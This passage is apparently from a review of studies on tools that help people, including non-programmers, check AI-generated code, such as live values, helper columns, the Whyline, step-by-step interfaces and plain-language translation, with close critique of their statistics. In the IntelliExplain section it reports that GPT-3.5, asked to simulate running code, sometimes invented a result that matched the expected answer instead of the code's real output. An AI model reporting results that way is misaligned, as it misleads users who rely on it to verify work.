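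Wilcox and colleagues also reported that weaker debuggers did better with live values, which would be encouraging for non-experts, but the evidence is weak. They called a student's performance "low" if the student corrected half of a program's faults or fewer. Fourteen students had at least one low performance, and only two of them did better without live values, which the paper reported as a significant difference (p < 0.01). But six of the other twelve had low performances on both programs, so they are no evidence for either version. Of the eight students whose performance changed, six did better with live values and two did better without. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. The students were also taking a senior computer science course, so even the weaker debuggers' results may not apply to non-programmers.

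Three quarters of the students were more confident about the program they had debugged with live values, even though they corrected almost the same share of faults without them. Everyone who used Krämer and colleagues' live editor also felt more confident that their code was correct.

### Is it the values or the speed?

The 90-second wait makes the 1997 result hard to apply today, when a short program usually runs almost at once. A fairer comparison is between a live display and a button that shows the same values on request. *An experimental study of the impact of visual semantic feedback* (Hundhausen and Brown, 2007) made this comparison with novice programmers. One group had no visual feedback, another could ask for a picture of the program's state, and a third had a picture that updated with every keystroke. Both groups with pictures wrote programs with significantly fewer errors than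 the group without. The automatic picture was no better than the one on request, and Hundhausen and Brown doubted that it was worth building. Their participants were the closest to non-experts in any of these experiments, but they were learning to write code themselves.

Krämer and colleagues studied ten experienced developers, some of whom could see live values. Those developers took 5.6 minutes on average to fix a bug they had introduced, compared with 18.5 minutes for the others (p = 0.027). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many bugs they introduced or how long the tasks took. Faster repair is valuable to a developer who is writing code and still remembers the last change, but someone who receives a finished program from an AI system has no last change to look at.

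Rein and colleagues thought that participants in earlier studies might have had too little practice with live tools, so they recruited 37 students who had used such tools for at least nine months. The students repaired faults in a computer game with about 3,000 lines of code. They worked faster with the live tools (p = 0.04), though this may be partly because they were used to the tools and found it awkward to work without them. Rein and colleagues had expected the benefit to depend on the task's complexity, but the difference between simple and complex tasks was not significant (p = 0.18).

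Only 2 of the 148 repairs in that experiment were wrong. The students knew that each task had exactly one fault, they had seen the game misbehave before they started, and the researchers had told them to stop only when they would be willing to commit the change to a real project. These conditions are sensible for a study of repair, but they meant that the students never had to decide whether anything was wrong, as users of AI-generated code do.

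In a follow-up, the same research group added a delay of 8 to 12 seconds to the live tools to see whether practised programmers would stop using them. Hirschfeld writes in *LIVE*, the final report on a project that ended in 2024, that they used the tools as much as before, though the experiment had only 12 valid sessions. A preliminary analysis of half the recordings suggests that the delay changed what they inspected. When the tools were slow, they spent almost 30% of their inspection time looking at the game's visible behaviour instead of its internal values, compared with 10% when the tools were fast.

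### Judging suggestions in LEAP

LEAP's study is the most relevant of these experiments because its participants had to judge AI-generated code. Ferdowsi and colleagues recruited 15 students and two professional engineers, all of whom used Python at least occasionally. Eight worked with live values, while the other nine had a Run button and could see a value only if the code printed it. LEAP generated its suggestions with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

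Everyone did two tasks, each with a fixed set of five suggestions and a ten-minute limit. In the letter-pair task, all five suggestions were wrong. The other task used pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Participants had to calculate statistics about small, medium and large dogs, and fill in any missing value with the average for dogs of that size. Two of the five suggestions were correct. Because eight of the ten suggestions were wrong, a suspicious participant would usually have been right, and nobody could mistake a correct suggestion for a wrong one in the letter-pair task.

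The researchers compared what participants believed about their final code with whether it was correct. A participant passed by submitting a correct solution, or by running out of time after correctly identifying what was wrong. Submitting a wrong solution without noticing the error counted as over-reliance. Running out of time while still checking counted as under-reliance. This is a loose use of the term, since a person who is still checking hasn't rejected anything.

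All eight participants who saw live values passed both tasks. Among those who didn't see them, three over-relied on the AI in the letter-pair task and three under-relied on it in the pandas task. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either task (p = .206 for each).

That figure comes from Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. Suppose live values make no difference, and three of the 17 people were going to fail the task whichever group they were in. There are 680 ways to choose three people out of 17. In 84 of them, all three happen to be in the group of nine, which gives a 12% chance of the result that Ferdowsi and colleagues saw. The two-sided test also counts any opposite result that is at least as unlikely, and here that means the 56 ways in which all three could be in the group of eight:

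p = (84 + 56) / 680 ≈ .206.

With groups this small and no failures among the eight, at least five of the nine would have had to fail for p to drop below the usual .05. Eight passes out of eight are also compatible with a true pass rate as low as 63%, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval.

One participant, P15, failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. Comparing five of nine with none of eight gives p = .029. Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't report this comparison, and it deserves little weight because it mixes people who accepted bad code with people who ran out of time, and because anyone who makes it now already knows the results. The pattern is a good reason to run a larger study, but it is too weak to support their conclusion that live values prevent over-reliance and under-reliance.

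The recordings show more about how live values might help. Five of the eight people with live values discovered the problem with ties by noticing in the intermediate values that several pairs had the same count. The other three used their own test cases or read the code. Among those without live values who judged the suggestions, five found the problem, only one of them through intermediate values.

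Of the three who missed it, one never ran the code. The other two ran a single suggestion on the string provided and did not notice the tie. One of them, P15, had relied on the comments, the plain-language notes that programmers put in code. The suggestion P15 chose opened with a comment saying that it resolved ties alphabetically, but the code did not. Trust in comments may be common among programmers. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) found that programmers at all levels of expertise adopted more AI-generated JavaScript when it had comments.

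In the pandas task, the three people who ran out of time had all struggled to see the values. One added a print instruction to every suggestion, re-ran each one, and then lost track of which had looked promising. Another saw the result of only one suggestion, because no other ended by printing something. With live values, people could click from one suggestion to the next and see everything at once. Five of them also typed in small calculations of their own, such as the average of a few cells, to use as an oracle for checking the program's result.

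Live values made the pandas task feel easier. Participants answered five workload questions after each task, and the group with live values reported significantly less mental demand (p = .039), effort (p = .015) and frustration (p = .0004), and felt they had done better (p = .048). Ferdowsi and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of questions. At a corrected threshold of .01 (.05 divided by five), only the difference in frustration is significant.

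Workload did not differ significantly between the groups in the letter-pair task. People with live values rated their performance slightly worse, perhaps because some knew they had run out of time before fixing the fault. They also tended to be less confident that their code was correct, although this difference could be chance. The two earlier studies found the opposite pattern in confidence. Lower confidence was appropriate here, since a third of the other group had handed in faulty code without knowing it.

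### Values without the code

Everyone in the LEAP study could read Python, and the live values appeared beside the code. But one participant said of the pandas task, "I was just looking at the runtime values on the side." If a programmer can judge a suggestion largely from its values, a non-programmer might be able to do some of the same checks.

How much a live display helps probably depends on the task. Participants treated the dog statistics as a one-off job that had to work only for the table in front of them, whereas the letter-pair program had to work for any string. A live display suits a one-off job because it shows the values the user cares about. Non-programmers often ask for such jobs, such as a summary of last year's sales. An app that other people will use is more like the letter-pair program, and someone has to choose inputs that would reveal its faults.

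Live values add less when the result already shows what each step did. LEAP's participants also worked on longer tasks, including drawing a chart. Those with live values spent about the same share of their time reading suggestions as those without, and Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that the chart already showed the effect of each line. They also note that a live display needs a complete program and small, well-chosen inputs, and can produce more values than anyone wants to read. They propose that AI systems could supply the test inputs and choose which values to show. Non-programmers would need this help most, but they would then depend on the AI system to choose the evidence for judging its own code.

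No replication of LEAP from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, nor has any study of live values with non-programmers. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested whether people without technical training could find flaws through plain-language explanations, and its findings suggest that other representations of a program may be more reliable. Live values are an obvious candidate, but probably not in LEAP's format. A biologist who can't read Python could still understand a clearly labeled list in which TG and AG both have a count of 2. She would understand much less about the comparison that produced the fault if it appeared only as "false" next to a line of code. Spreadsheets come closer to what she needs because they can show each intermediate result in a helper column with a plain-language heading.

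## Showing the steps behind a result

Spreadsheet users who can't follow a long formula often split it across *helper columns*, each holding one part of the calculation. A tool can split an AI-generated formula the same way.

### Splitting a formula into columns

Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, in *ColDeco*, describe an Excel add-in that creates helper columns automatically. (Ferdowsi also led the LEAP study.) In their example, an analyst asks for a column of initials, using the first letter of each part of a person's name. The AI system writes code that amounts to

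initials = (first letter of first name + first letter of middle name) + first letter of last name.

At the top level, the code has two parts, one inside the brackets and one outside. When the analyst clicks "Expand", ColDeco gives each part its own column. A second click splits the bracketed part into two more columns. ColDeco can't split a part that only takes a letter from an existing column.

The first few results look right, but two of the 11 people have no middle name, and their initials are missing. The helper columns show that the first and last initials are correct for everyone, but the middle initial is a red "EMPTY" for these two people, and this error carries through to the result.

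ColDeco fills each helper column by running a piece of the generated code, and it writes the headings from fixed templates. The columns therefore can't misrepresent the program the way NeuroSync's task diagram could, because a separate model generated that diagram.

In a table with thousands of rows, the analyst might never scroll far enough to see a missing result. ColDeco therefore sorts values into rough categories such as error, blank, true or positive, and groups the rows whose categories match in every column, including the helper columns. It displays one row from each group and the group's size. The initials table shrinks from 11 rows to two, one for the nine people with initials and one for the two without.

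### A discount that tests the wrong number

Anyone who scrolled down far enough would notice missing initials, even without helper columns. The columns are more useful when a wrong result looks plausible. For example, a shop owner might ask for 10% off every order over £100, but the generated formula might compare £100 with the price of a single item instead of the order total.

| Order | Item price | Quantity | Helper: order total | Helper: item price is over £100 | Amount due | Correct amount (not displayed) |
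|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 1 | £120 | TRUE | £108 | £108 |
| 2 | £40 | 3 | £120 | FALSE | £120 | £108 |
| 3 | £20 | 2 | £40 | FALSE | £40 | £40 |

The £120 due for order 2 is believable, so the owner would have to work out the discount herself to know it was wrong. The helper columns show a total of £120 next to the word FALSE, under a heading that contains the wrong number.

Grouping the rows could hide this fault. ColDeco's rules put orders 2 and 3 in the same group, because all their numbers are positive and the test is false for both. If order 3 represented the group, the owner would see £40 due on a £40 order and find nothing wrong. The groups reflect what the program does, so when a program doesn't make a distinction that matters, the rows it gets wrong can be grouped with rows it gets right.

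### What ColDeco's users found

Ferdowsi and colleagues asked 24 people to judge the AI-generated results of four spreadsheet requests. Each person judged two with helper columns and two without, and had up to seven minutes for each. For all four, they could also use grouped rows and plain-language descriptions of the code. The code was correct for the two easier tasks, calculating purchase totals and the length of events. It was wrong in a few rows for the two harder tasks, labelling popular TV shows and rounding book prices to end in 4, 5 or 9.

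Participants were right in 43 of 48 attempts when the code was correct, so the false alarm rate was at most about 10%. When the code was faulty, they were right in only 20 of 48 attempts (42%), while 16 ran out of time and 12 ended in a wrong diagnosis. Ferdowsi and colleagues blame time pressure for the low success rate, and 63% of those who finished were right. But the faulty tasks were also the harder ones, so we can't tell from the study how much of the drop came from the difficulty of spotting faults.

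Helper columns did not improve these results. In the TV task, 2 of 12 people were right with helper columns, compared with 7 of 12 without, though that difference could be chance (Fisher's exact test on the right answers gives p ≈ .09). The program in this task was a chain of conditions with the fault in the last one, so people had to expand the formula four times to reach the values they needed. Those who had helper columns were also less confident in their answers (p = .046), so the columns didn't give them false reassurance. In the book task, the number of people who were right differed by only one between the two versions.

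Participants rated the descriptions, the grouped rows and the helper columns at 4.3 or more out of 5, and the researchers report that people preferred having all three together. But everyone had the descriptions and grouped rows, and nobody worked without a tool, so the results don't show whether either feature helped people find faults, alone or in combination. Eleven people ranked the grouped rows last. Some couldn't work out what the groups meant, and one suggested that the tool state how they differed.

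The participants worked without seeing the code, as a non-programmer would. But 18 of the 24 were at least moderately experienced programmers, and the researchers did not report the other six people's results separately. Someone who has never programmed might find a chain of conditions harder to follow, even when laid out in columns.

### Asking why something didn't happen

ColDeco leaves users to decide which parts of a formula to open, while the Whyline starts from something the user has noticed. Ko and Myers built the Whyline for Alice, a system for making animated 3D worlds by dragging instructions into place (*Designing the Whyline*, 2004). Users could press a "why" button and choose a question about what had or hadn't happened on the screen.

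One participant, whom the paper calls Ellen, was making a Pac-Man game. She expected Pac-Man to shrink when the ghost touched him, but he stayed the same size, so she chose "Why didn't Pac resize .5?" from the menu. The answer was a timeline showing that a condition was false because Pac-Man had already eaten the big dot. Eating the dot stops the ghost from chasing him, so the game was working correctly and Ellen had misread the situation. Without an answer, she might have looked for a bug that didn't exist. A person judging AI-generated code could also misread what a correct program did and reject it.

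To answer such questions, the Whyline records the values the program sets and uses as it runs. Its menu lists the changes that happened on screen and others that the code could have made. For a "why didn't" question, it finds the code that would have made the change, then the condition that stopped it from running, and then the events that set the values in the condition. It leaves out unrelated events. The user can drag a cursor along the timeline to see the world as it was at any moment.

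Ko and Myers compared people making the Pac-Man game with and without the Whyline. For the six problems that came up in both groups, people took an average of 156 seconds to find the cause without the Whyline and 20 seconds with it. In 90 minutes, people with the Whyline completed an average of 3.2 of the game's six parts, compared with 2.25 without it.

These are large differences, but only nine people took part, four without the Whyline and five with it. The two groups came from separate studies, and each of the six comparisons was between two people's times. Ko and Myers also kept improving the tool between sessions. The first person found it useful for none of three questions, while the last found it useful for all five. More importantly, timing started only after someone had noticed that something was wrong. The times show how quickly people explained a failure, but do not measure how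 many faults they would have noticed in a program somebody else had written.

Ko later reported that a version for Java helped developers locate faults significantly faster than breakpoint debugging, in which they pause the program at chosen lines. Adapting the idea for non-programmers would take more work. Alice's output consists mostly of visible objects moving or changing, which keeps the menu of questions manageable, but Ko and Myers warned that other software would produce an overwhelming number. The answers also use names from the code, which the participants had written themselves. A non-programmer could probably guess what "BigDot.isEaten" means, but names in AI-generated code may be much less obvious.

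### Checking an analysis one step at a time

Later researchers applied similar ideas to chatbots that analyse uploaded data. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people use ChatGPT with a plugin that ran code. Replies contained 24 lines of code on average. The participants, who regularly analysed data, often lost track of what the AI system had assumed about the data, and 36 of their 301 prompts corrected an assumption.

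The researchers then built two interfaces that display these assumptions and let people edit them. Stepwise divides a request into small goals. For each one, it lists the assumptions and planned actions, waits for the user to edit or accept them, then runs the code and displays the result. Phasewise handles the whole request at once. It presents assumptions about every relevant column, then a plan, then the code. Both used GPT-4 Turbo, as did an ordinary chat interface built for comparison.

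Eighteen people proficient in Python did two tasks with each interface. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI system failed all ten trial runs of each task. Each task had two faults to fix, and the researcher checked the result when a participant said it was correct.

| Interface | Results declared correct with a fault remaining | Share of 36 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 13 | 36% |
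| Phasewise | 10 | 28% |
| Stepwise | 8 | 22% |

The results were better with Stepwise, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = .606). If the true rates were 36% and 22%, an experimenter would need about 160 independent attempts with each interface for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because every task began with faults, the study did not measure false alarms.

Participants nevertheless rated checking as significantly easier with Stepwise and Phasewise than with the chat interface, and felt more in control. One said they felt less need to check Stepwise's final result because they had inspected each step. That is reasonable only if the steps were the right ones and none was missing.

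Some code overwrote its intermediate tables or calculated the result all at once, which left nothing to inspect between the data and the answer. Several participants therefore asked for more intermediate results. One added a step to the plan that would display a few groups of data to check by hand. A non-programmer could make the same request, although these participants relied heavily on reading the code, and one of them said, "You have to know how to code."

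*WaitGPT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is designed to let people follow a data analysis without reading code. Its design followed interviews with eight experienced users of ChatGPT's data analysis feature, seven of whom hardly ever opened the code panel while the feature was working. WaitGPT draws a diagram as the code arrives, with a box for each operation, such as filtering or sorting. Small pictures of tables move between the boxes and change size with the number of rows and columns.

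In one scenario, a lecturer asks WaitGPT to compare the performance of students from different backgrounds, using a spreadsheet of student profiles and another of assignment scores. She sees in WaitGPT's diagram that the number of rows falls when the program merges the two, and changes the merge to match on student IDs. She can spot the problem without understanding the code because she knows that students' records shouldn't disappear. Xie and colleagues report that the diagram helped people detect errors and raised their confidence in the results. This finding is promising but tentative, because the study had only 12 participants.

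NeuroSync (2025) lets people edit the steps before any code exists. *AdaLens* (2026) presents an interactive storyline for monitoring and steering long-running analyses by AI agents. These analyses can involve far more steps than a spreadsheet formula.

### Steps that are missing

A display of the steps a program took can't directly show a step it should have taken but didn't. Suppose the lecturer's spreadsheet records an excused absence as a score of 0. A student who scored 80 and 70 and was excused from the third assignment should have an average of 75, but the program returns 50. The diagram would show the program loading the spreadsheets, merging them, grouping the scores by student and calculating each average. Every box would be correct, and the number of rows would be what she expected. She would have to realize on her own that the program also needs a step to remove excused assignments.

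Such faults are common. Xie and colleagues list missing steps among the problems that ChatGPT users described to them. Many of the faults in the Kazemitabaar study were also omissions. For example, when participants asked for popular Korean dramas with only one genre, the AI system failed to remove those whose genre was "Unknown". One participant found this fault easily with Phasewise, using its summary of the values in the genre column rather than its list of steps. Participants also asked 82 questions of their own in a side panel, and roughly three quarters concerned the data and its limitations. To find missing steps, examining the input data may be more useful than reading a detailed account of the calculation.

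The Whyline can reveal some omissions because it lets users ask why something didn't happen. One participant had written code to move the ghost but had forgotten to make anything trigger it. While she was browsing the menu of "why didn't" questions, the tool highlighted the unused code, and she found the mistake in 8 seconds. Someone without the Whyline took 75 seconds to find the same mistake. But the menu only covers code that exists, so if an AI system never wrote any code to move the ghost, there would be no question about it. The missing question might be a clue, but the user would have to notice it.

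### What each extra step costs

Each step shown gives users more to read and understand. Participants felt significantly more overwhelmed by information with Phasewise than with the chat interface (p = .008). One ColDeco participant got confused when expanding the formula showed columns for cases they weren't interested in.

Showing more steps also gives users more chances to raise false alarms. Suppose a user wrongly doubts a correct step 2% of the time, and rejects the whole program if she doubts any step. She would reject a correct five-step program 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% of the time, and a correct 20-step program about 33% of the time. This assumes her doubts about each step are independent, which real doubts wouldn't be. She could also investigate before rejecting anything, but that would take more time.

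Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest displaying only the columns that affect a value the user has chosen, much as the Whyline leaves out unrelated events. Kazemitabaar and colleagues propose running the whole analysis first and then letting people open individual steps. Several of their participants wanted to see a result before examining how the AI system reached it. Seeing the result first would save effort when it was obviously wrong, because the user would know to look for a mistake. If the result looked plausible, like the £120 due for order 2, she might never open the steps.

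## Describing generated code in plain language

Helper columns and diagrams show what each step produced, but the user still has to work out what the step was for. An interface can also describe the code in ordinary sentences, which a user who can't read Python can compare with what she wanted. How much she can learn from them depends on whether a language model writes a free-form summary of the code or a conventional program translates the code by fixed rules.

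### Summaries and translations

Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that emails everyone who hasn't ordered for a year. The AI system writes code that amounts to

if days since last order > 365 and country = "UK": send the reminder.

The owner has customers abroad and never mentioned the UK. If she asks a language model to summarize the code, it might write, "This program sends a reminder to customers who haven't ordered in over a year." That is a fair summary, but it leaves out the mistaken restriction to UK customers. A rule-based translator would include it, writing something like, "For each customer, if (days since last order is more than 365) and (country is UK), send the reminder."

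The translator first turns the code into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together. In this tree, the "if" has a condition and an action below it, and the condition is an "and" with two comparisons below that. The translator has a template for each kind of part. Its template for "and" is "(left side) and (right side)", and it can't fill this in without translating both sides, so the country has to appear in the translation. If it has no template for a piece of code, it must stop or mark the gap.

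A language model's description of code will usually be accurate, but nothing forces it to include a phrase for every condition. A summary also has to leave things out, so the model must predict which details the reader can do without. If it is given the original request, it may well drop the details the user never asked for, which are the ones she most needs to see. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) gives an example in which a tool's explanation to a non-technical user omits the contents, owner, group and mode, the kind of settings that determine what is in a file and who can open it.

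Free descriptions can also be false. The comment that misled P15 in the LEAP study wrongly described the code as resolving ties alphabetically, whereas a translation of the code would have contained nothing about ties.

Translations can also fail readers because they get longer as the code does and usually copy its names, even misleading ones. If an AI system stores the price of a single item under the name "order total", the translation will read "if order total is more than 100". It preserves the condition, but a reader will still think it checks the total for the whole order.

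### When an accurate summary hides the fault

In *IntelliExplain*, Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) first watched ten students try to correct faulty code by chatting with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In more than 85% of conversations, the students asked for an explanation of every line, but half of them later said these explanations were too long and complicated. In about a third of conversations, they asked the model to simulate running the code. The model sometimes made up a final result that matched the expected answer rather than what the code would have produced, and students who relied on these simulations were often misled.

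IntelliExplain replaces these explanations with shorter ones, also written by the model. For SQL, a language for querying databases, the model turns the query back into a question in the user's style. One user asked how many different left-handed winners had played in the WTA Championships, a tennis tournament. The restated question specified winners whose "opponents were not left-handed", which showed that the query included a condition the user hadn't requested. For Python, the model writes a brief summary and then outlines the program's logic.

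Ten other students tried the same 20 tasks with IntelliExplain. GPT-3.5 had got all of them wrong on its first attempt.

| | Success with ordinary chat | Success with IntelliExplain |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | 10.3% | 21.9% |
| Python | 26.4% | 51.8% |

The reported p-values (.042 for SQL and .021 for Python) fit a one-sided test, which doesn't check whether IntelliExplain made things worse. A two-sided test would roughly double them, leaving only the Python gain below .05. That gain may also have come from IntelliExplain running the code and displaying the results. Students had the expected answers for the Python tasks, so they could see that a program had failed before they read its description, and seven of the ten looked at the results first. For SQL they relied mainly on the restated question, and 78% of attempts still failed.

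These students were beginners, and 19 of the 20 in the two groups had taken an introductory Python course. Only two had any database experience, so the SQL results are closer to what a non-programmer might achieve. Every task began with faulty code, so neither result measures how often students would mistake correct code for faulty code.

Yan and colleagues also examined GPT-3.5's descriptions of 30 faulty SQL queries and 30 faulty Python programs, picked at random. Only one description was inaccurate, but just 15 of the 29 accurate SQL descriptions and 20 of the 30 Python descriptions revealed the fault. Someone who read the accurate descriptions perfectly, with nothing else to go on, would therefore catch about 52% of the SQL faults and 67% of the Python faults. A reader who caught four in five of the revealed faults would catch only 41% and 53%. A newer model might choose which details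 to include better, but any summary has to leave some out.

### Translating the code back into a request

Rule-based translation for spreadsheet users goes back at least to *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023). The paper's Excel add-in sends a user's request to Codex, an early OpenAI code-writing model, runs the resulting Python and displays the answer without the code. It then translates the code into short steps that the user can edit and send back as a new request. The researchers call this *grounded abstraction matching*. They wanted the steps to teach people how to phrase requests, but the steps also let people see what the program had done.

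In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and wants each one's average mission length. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, so his average is 1,653.5 hours. The program counts missions by counting the letters "STS", which appear in the names of Space Shuttle flights. Only one of Acaba's missions has those letters, so the program would give him an average of 3,307 hours. Astronauts with no "STS" missions get an empty cell, which makes the journalist suspicious. She then finds the cause in the second step, "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions". The step also shows her that she can't trust plausible numbers like Acaba's, which are harder to notice than an empty cell.

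A literal translation would sometimes have confused non-programmers. Python counts positions in a list from 0, so its "position 1" is the second item. The translator adds 1 before displaying a position and subtracts it before sending the steps back to the model. It also replaces the programming term "string" with "text".

Liu and colleagues tested whether the steps worked as requests by feeding them back to Codex and running the new code. The output matched the original about 85% of the time. This is only an indirect test of accuracy, because Codex could misread an accurate description.

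The user study compared these steps with general advice on phrasing requests, such as breaking a task into parts. Twelve people used each version. All 24 completed all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in the time they took or the number of requests they made. But those with translated steps were better at recognizing a partly right answer. They moved on to the next part of the task 19 times, compared with seven in the other group. Most of the gap came from a task that required flagging houses that met three criteria. The program often applied only one or two of the criteria, and the steps showed which ones.

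In another task, participants had to count New Orleans's Super Bowl wins. One "immediately" saw from the steps that the program had looked in the "Host City" column, so it was counting the games the city had hosted. These examples are encouraging, but the study didn't measure how often participants caught faults. Its participants also had more technical knowledge than many non-experts. Only three of the 24 reported little or no programming experience, while 14 were moderately or highly experienced.

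### What marketing professionals noticed

Both studies asked people to get a program working, so their success rates reflect both finding a fault and fixing it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Yuvraj Virk and Dongyu Liu asked people only to find faults. They recruited ten professionals in marketing, sales and business development, none of whom had worked in programming or data science. Each read eight AI-generated analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary TV company.

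Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, wrote the code and described its methods and results. Virk and Liu then edited the descriptions by hand to make them complete, faithful to the code and accessible to a non-technical reader. Participants worked from these descriptions and never saw the code. The descriptions were better than an AI product could guarantee, and any faults participants missed can't be blamed on an inaccurate summary.

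The researchers also tried hard to make people suspicious. Each task had a highlighted warning that the AI system often made mistakes, some hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticizing it. The three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Even so, participants caught no flaw consistently, and some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision were missed by everyone.

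Lack of technical training doesn't fully explain this. Participants reported 79 valid flaws in total, 72% of which involved technical content, but they missed others that required only careful reading. In one task, the AI system had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 and estimate how much sales would rise. It tested only $1,000, and half of the participants didn't notice.

A second survey, with 18 new participants, tested whether a clearer layout would help. Everyone saw four analyses divided into steps, and four more that also listed two alternative methods for each step.

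| Description | People who noticed that the system tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

Separating the steps may have made the single price stand out, while the alternatives gave people more technical material to read. But the numbers are too small to be sure, with Fisher's exact test giving p ≈ .13 for the difference between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9. The comparison with the first survey is even weaker, because Virk and Liu generated new analyses for the second. This flaw was also the only one for which the layout made a substantial difference. On four of the other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. The extra material may have encouraged them to think harder, but the researchers treat this as early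 evidence.

Explaining a technical term did not always make it useful. One analysis compared two ways of predicting sales by their mean squared error, correctly defined as the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. The better method scored 133,936,095. Its square root is about 11,600, so the predictions were typically off by roughly that much, in whatever unit the sales were recorded. A manager would need to compare this with normal weekly sales to know whether the predictions were any good. A chief marketing officer who read this analysis complained, "we're just supposed to trust the results." Several participants wanted graphs or concrete figures instead.

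All eight analyses contained at least one flaw, so the surveys don't provide a false alarm rate. Some criticisms were mistaken, though. For example, one participant thought the system should have used more of the data for testing its predictions than for developing them, the reverse of normal practice.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

Participants were better at criticizing what the AI system had done than at noticing what it had left out. When it had to suggest new variables for predicting sales, nobody named the ones it should have added. When it had to explain sudden peaks in sales, most participants failed to notice that it had ignored holidays, even though marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales.

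Like diagrams of a program's steps, descriptions can't show a step that is missing. Someone who reads that the system tested a price of $1,000 can check the request and see a range of prices, but nothing in the analysis would make them think of holidays. Virk and Liu also found that people often commented on the method in general terms instead of examining each step, which would make them less likely to look for gaps.

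Rule-based translation doesn't solve the problem, because it can only preserve conditions that are in the code. The participants who noticed a missing criterion in the house task could compare one short list with another, because the task instructions listed all three criteria. The marketing professionals would have had to list the criteria themselves.

### Linking the description to the request

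*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents VLP, a system that automates part of this comparison. It is named after literate programming, Donald Knuth's idea that programmers should write programs primarily for people to read. VLP translates AI-generated Python into a restricted form of English, looks for places where the translation and the user's request disagree, and asks the user about them.

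Fixed rules translate most of the code, including the conditions, the loops and the order of events. But Python programs rely heavily on libraries of ready-made functions, and a fixed rule would simply repeat their names, which can be obscure. For these functions, and for some compact expressions such as sorting rules, a language model writes a short phrase describing the action. The rules still describe the inputs, the surrounding conditions and where the result goes. The model could describe a library function wrongly, but it can't omit the condition that decides when the function runs. Yuan and colleagues did not test the accuracy of the descriptions separately, because fixed rules produce most of the text.

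VLP then divides both the request and the description into small units, such as one action or one condition. For each unit of the request, it retrieves the three most similar units of the description, and a language model decides which of them really correspond. Suppose the shop owner had also asked for a list of everyone who received a reminder. The links could expose three kinds of fault:

| What VLP finds | Possible fault | Example in the reminder program |
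|---|---|---|
| Part of the request has no match in the description | A missing step | The program keeps no list of recipients |
| Part of the description has no match in the request | An unwanted step | The program skips customers outside the UK |
| Matching parts differ | A wrong operation or value | The program waits 265 days instead of 365 |

A language model also checks whether steps happen in the right order and whether the request was too vague to decide between options. VLP highlights the suspicious lines and displays a question about each. The user can accept the suggested correction, keep the line, or explain what they meant, and VLP changes the code to match.

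The first row of the table turns some omissions into questions, so the user doesn't have to notice them unaided. But the owner gets the question about recipients only because she asked for the list. If a marketing manager asked why sales peaked and didn't mention holidays, the request would contain no holiday unit to leave unmatched. The model's output might still mention holidays if the model had enough marketing knowledge, but the links would not ensure that.

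Once the user has approved the description, VLP applies a form of formal verification called *bounded model checking*. The checker treats the inputs as unknowns, rather than trying a few chosen ones, and searches the program's possible paths, up to a set limit, for one that breaks a stated rule. The rule for a sorting function might be that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the function turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, the checker could report this as a counterexample, and VLP would send it back to the model for repair.

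The user has to approve the rule first, and she could overlook an omission in it too. If the rule required only that the output be in order, a function that always returned an empty list would pass. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* notes that when users leave something out of their request, comparing the request with the formal rules is unlikely to reveal the gap.

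### Who judged the descriptions

Yuan and colleagues collected bugs from 148 difficult programming tasks to find out how many a plain-language description could reveal. The bugs were visible in the description in 156 of 191 cases for code by DeepSeek V4 Flash (82%) and 169 of 203 for code by Claude Opus 4.7 (83%). Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request was vague and the model had made a plausible guess, such as filtering out records the user wanted to keep. Most of the other visible bugs involved details such as a wrong value or a missing step. The bugs that weren't visible concerned Python itself, such as a library function used incorrectly.

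These shares are higher than the 67% that Yan and colleagues found for Python summaries, as one would expect if translation preserves more detail, although the models and tasks were different. But no non-experts took part in the bug study. Two experienced programmers judged whether each bug was visible, and they had the code, the tests and the error message. A bug is much easier to find in a description when you already know what it is, so these figures, like the 52% and 67% for IntelliExplain, are an upper limit on what a reader might find.

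VLP's largest reported gains also came without human users. Across two collections of tasks, with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, VLP raised the share of programs that passed every test from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. A language model played the user and answered VLP's questions using a copy of the correct program. The gains therefore show what VLP could achieve with well-informed answers, which a non-expert can't always give. A real shop owner would know whether she wanted to include foreign customers, but she might not know how a financial calculation should treat missing data.

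Yuan and colleagues had independent judges score the simulated and real answers for correctness. The simulated user's agreement with real users was 0.69 out of a maximum of 1, close to the 0.72 between real users. But this measure doesn't show which answers were better. The agreement would also have been 0.69 if every simulated answer had received full marks of 2 and the real answers had averaged 1.38.

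Eight people took part in the main study with real users, four professional programmers and four with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed at first. Each person used VLP for two tasks and three other methods for the rest, one of which was TiCoder, which asks users about test cases. VLP was tried 16 times in total, only eight of them by people with little experience. It produced more correct programs than the faster methods, and participants rated it highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident in the result. The researchers did not report the less experienced group's results separately. Every program was incorrect at the start, so the study can't show whether VLP's questions would lead people to break working code.

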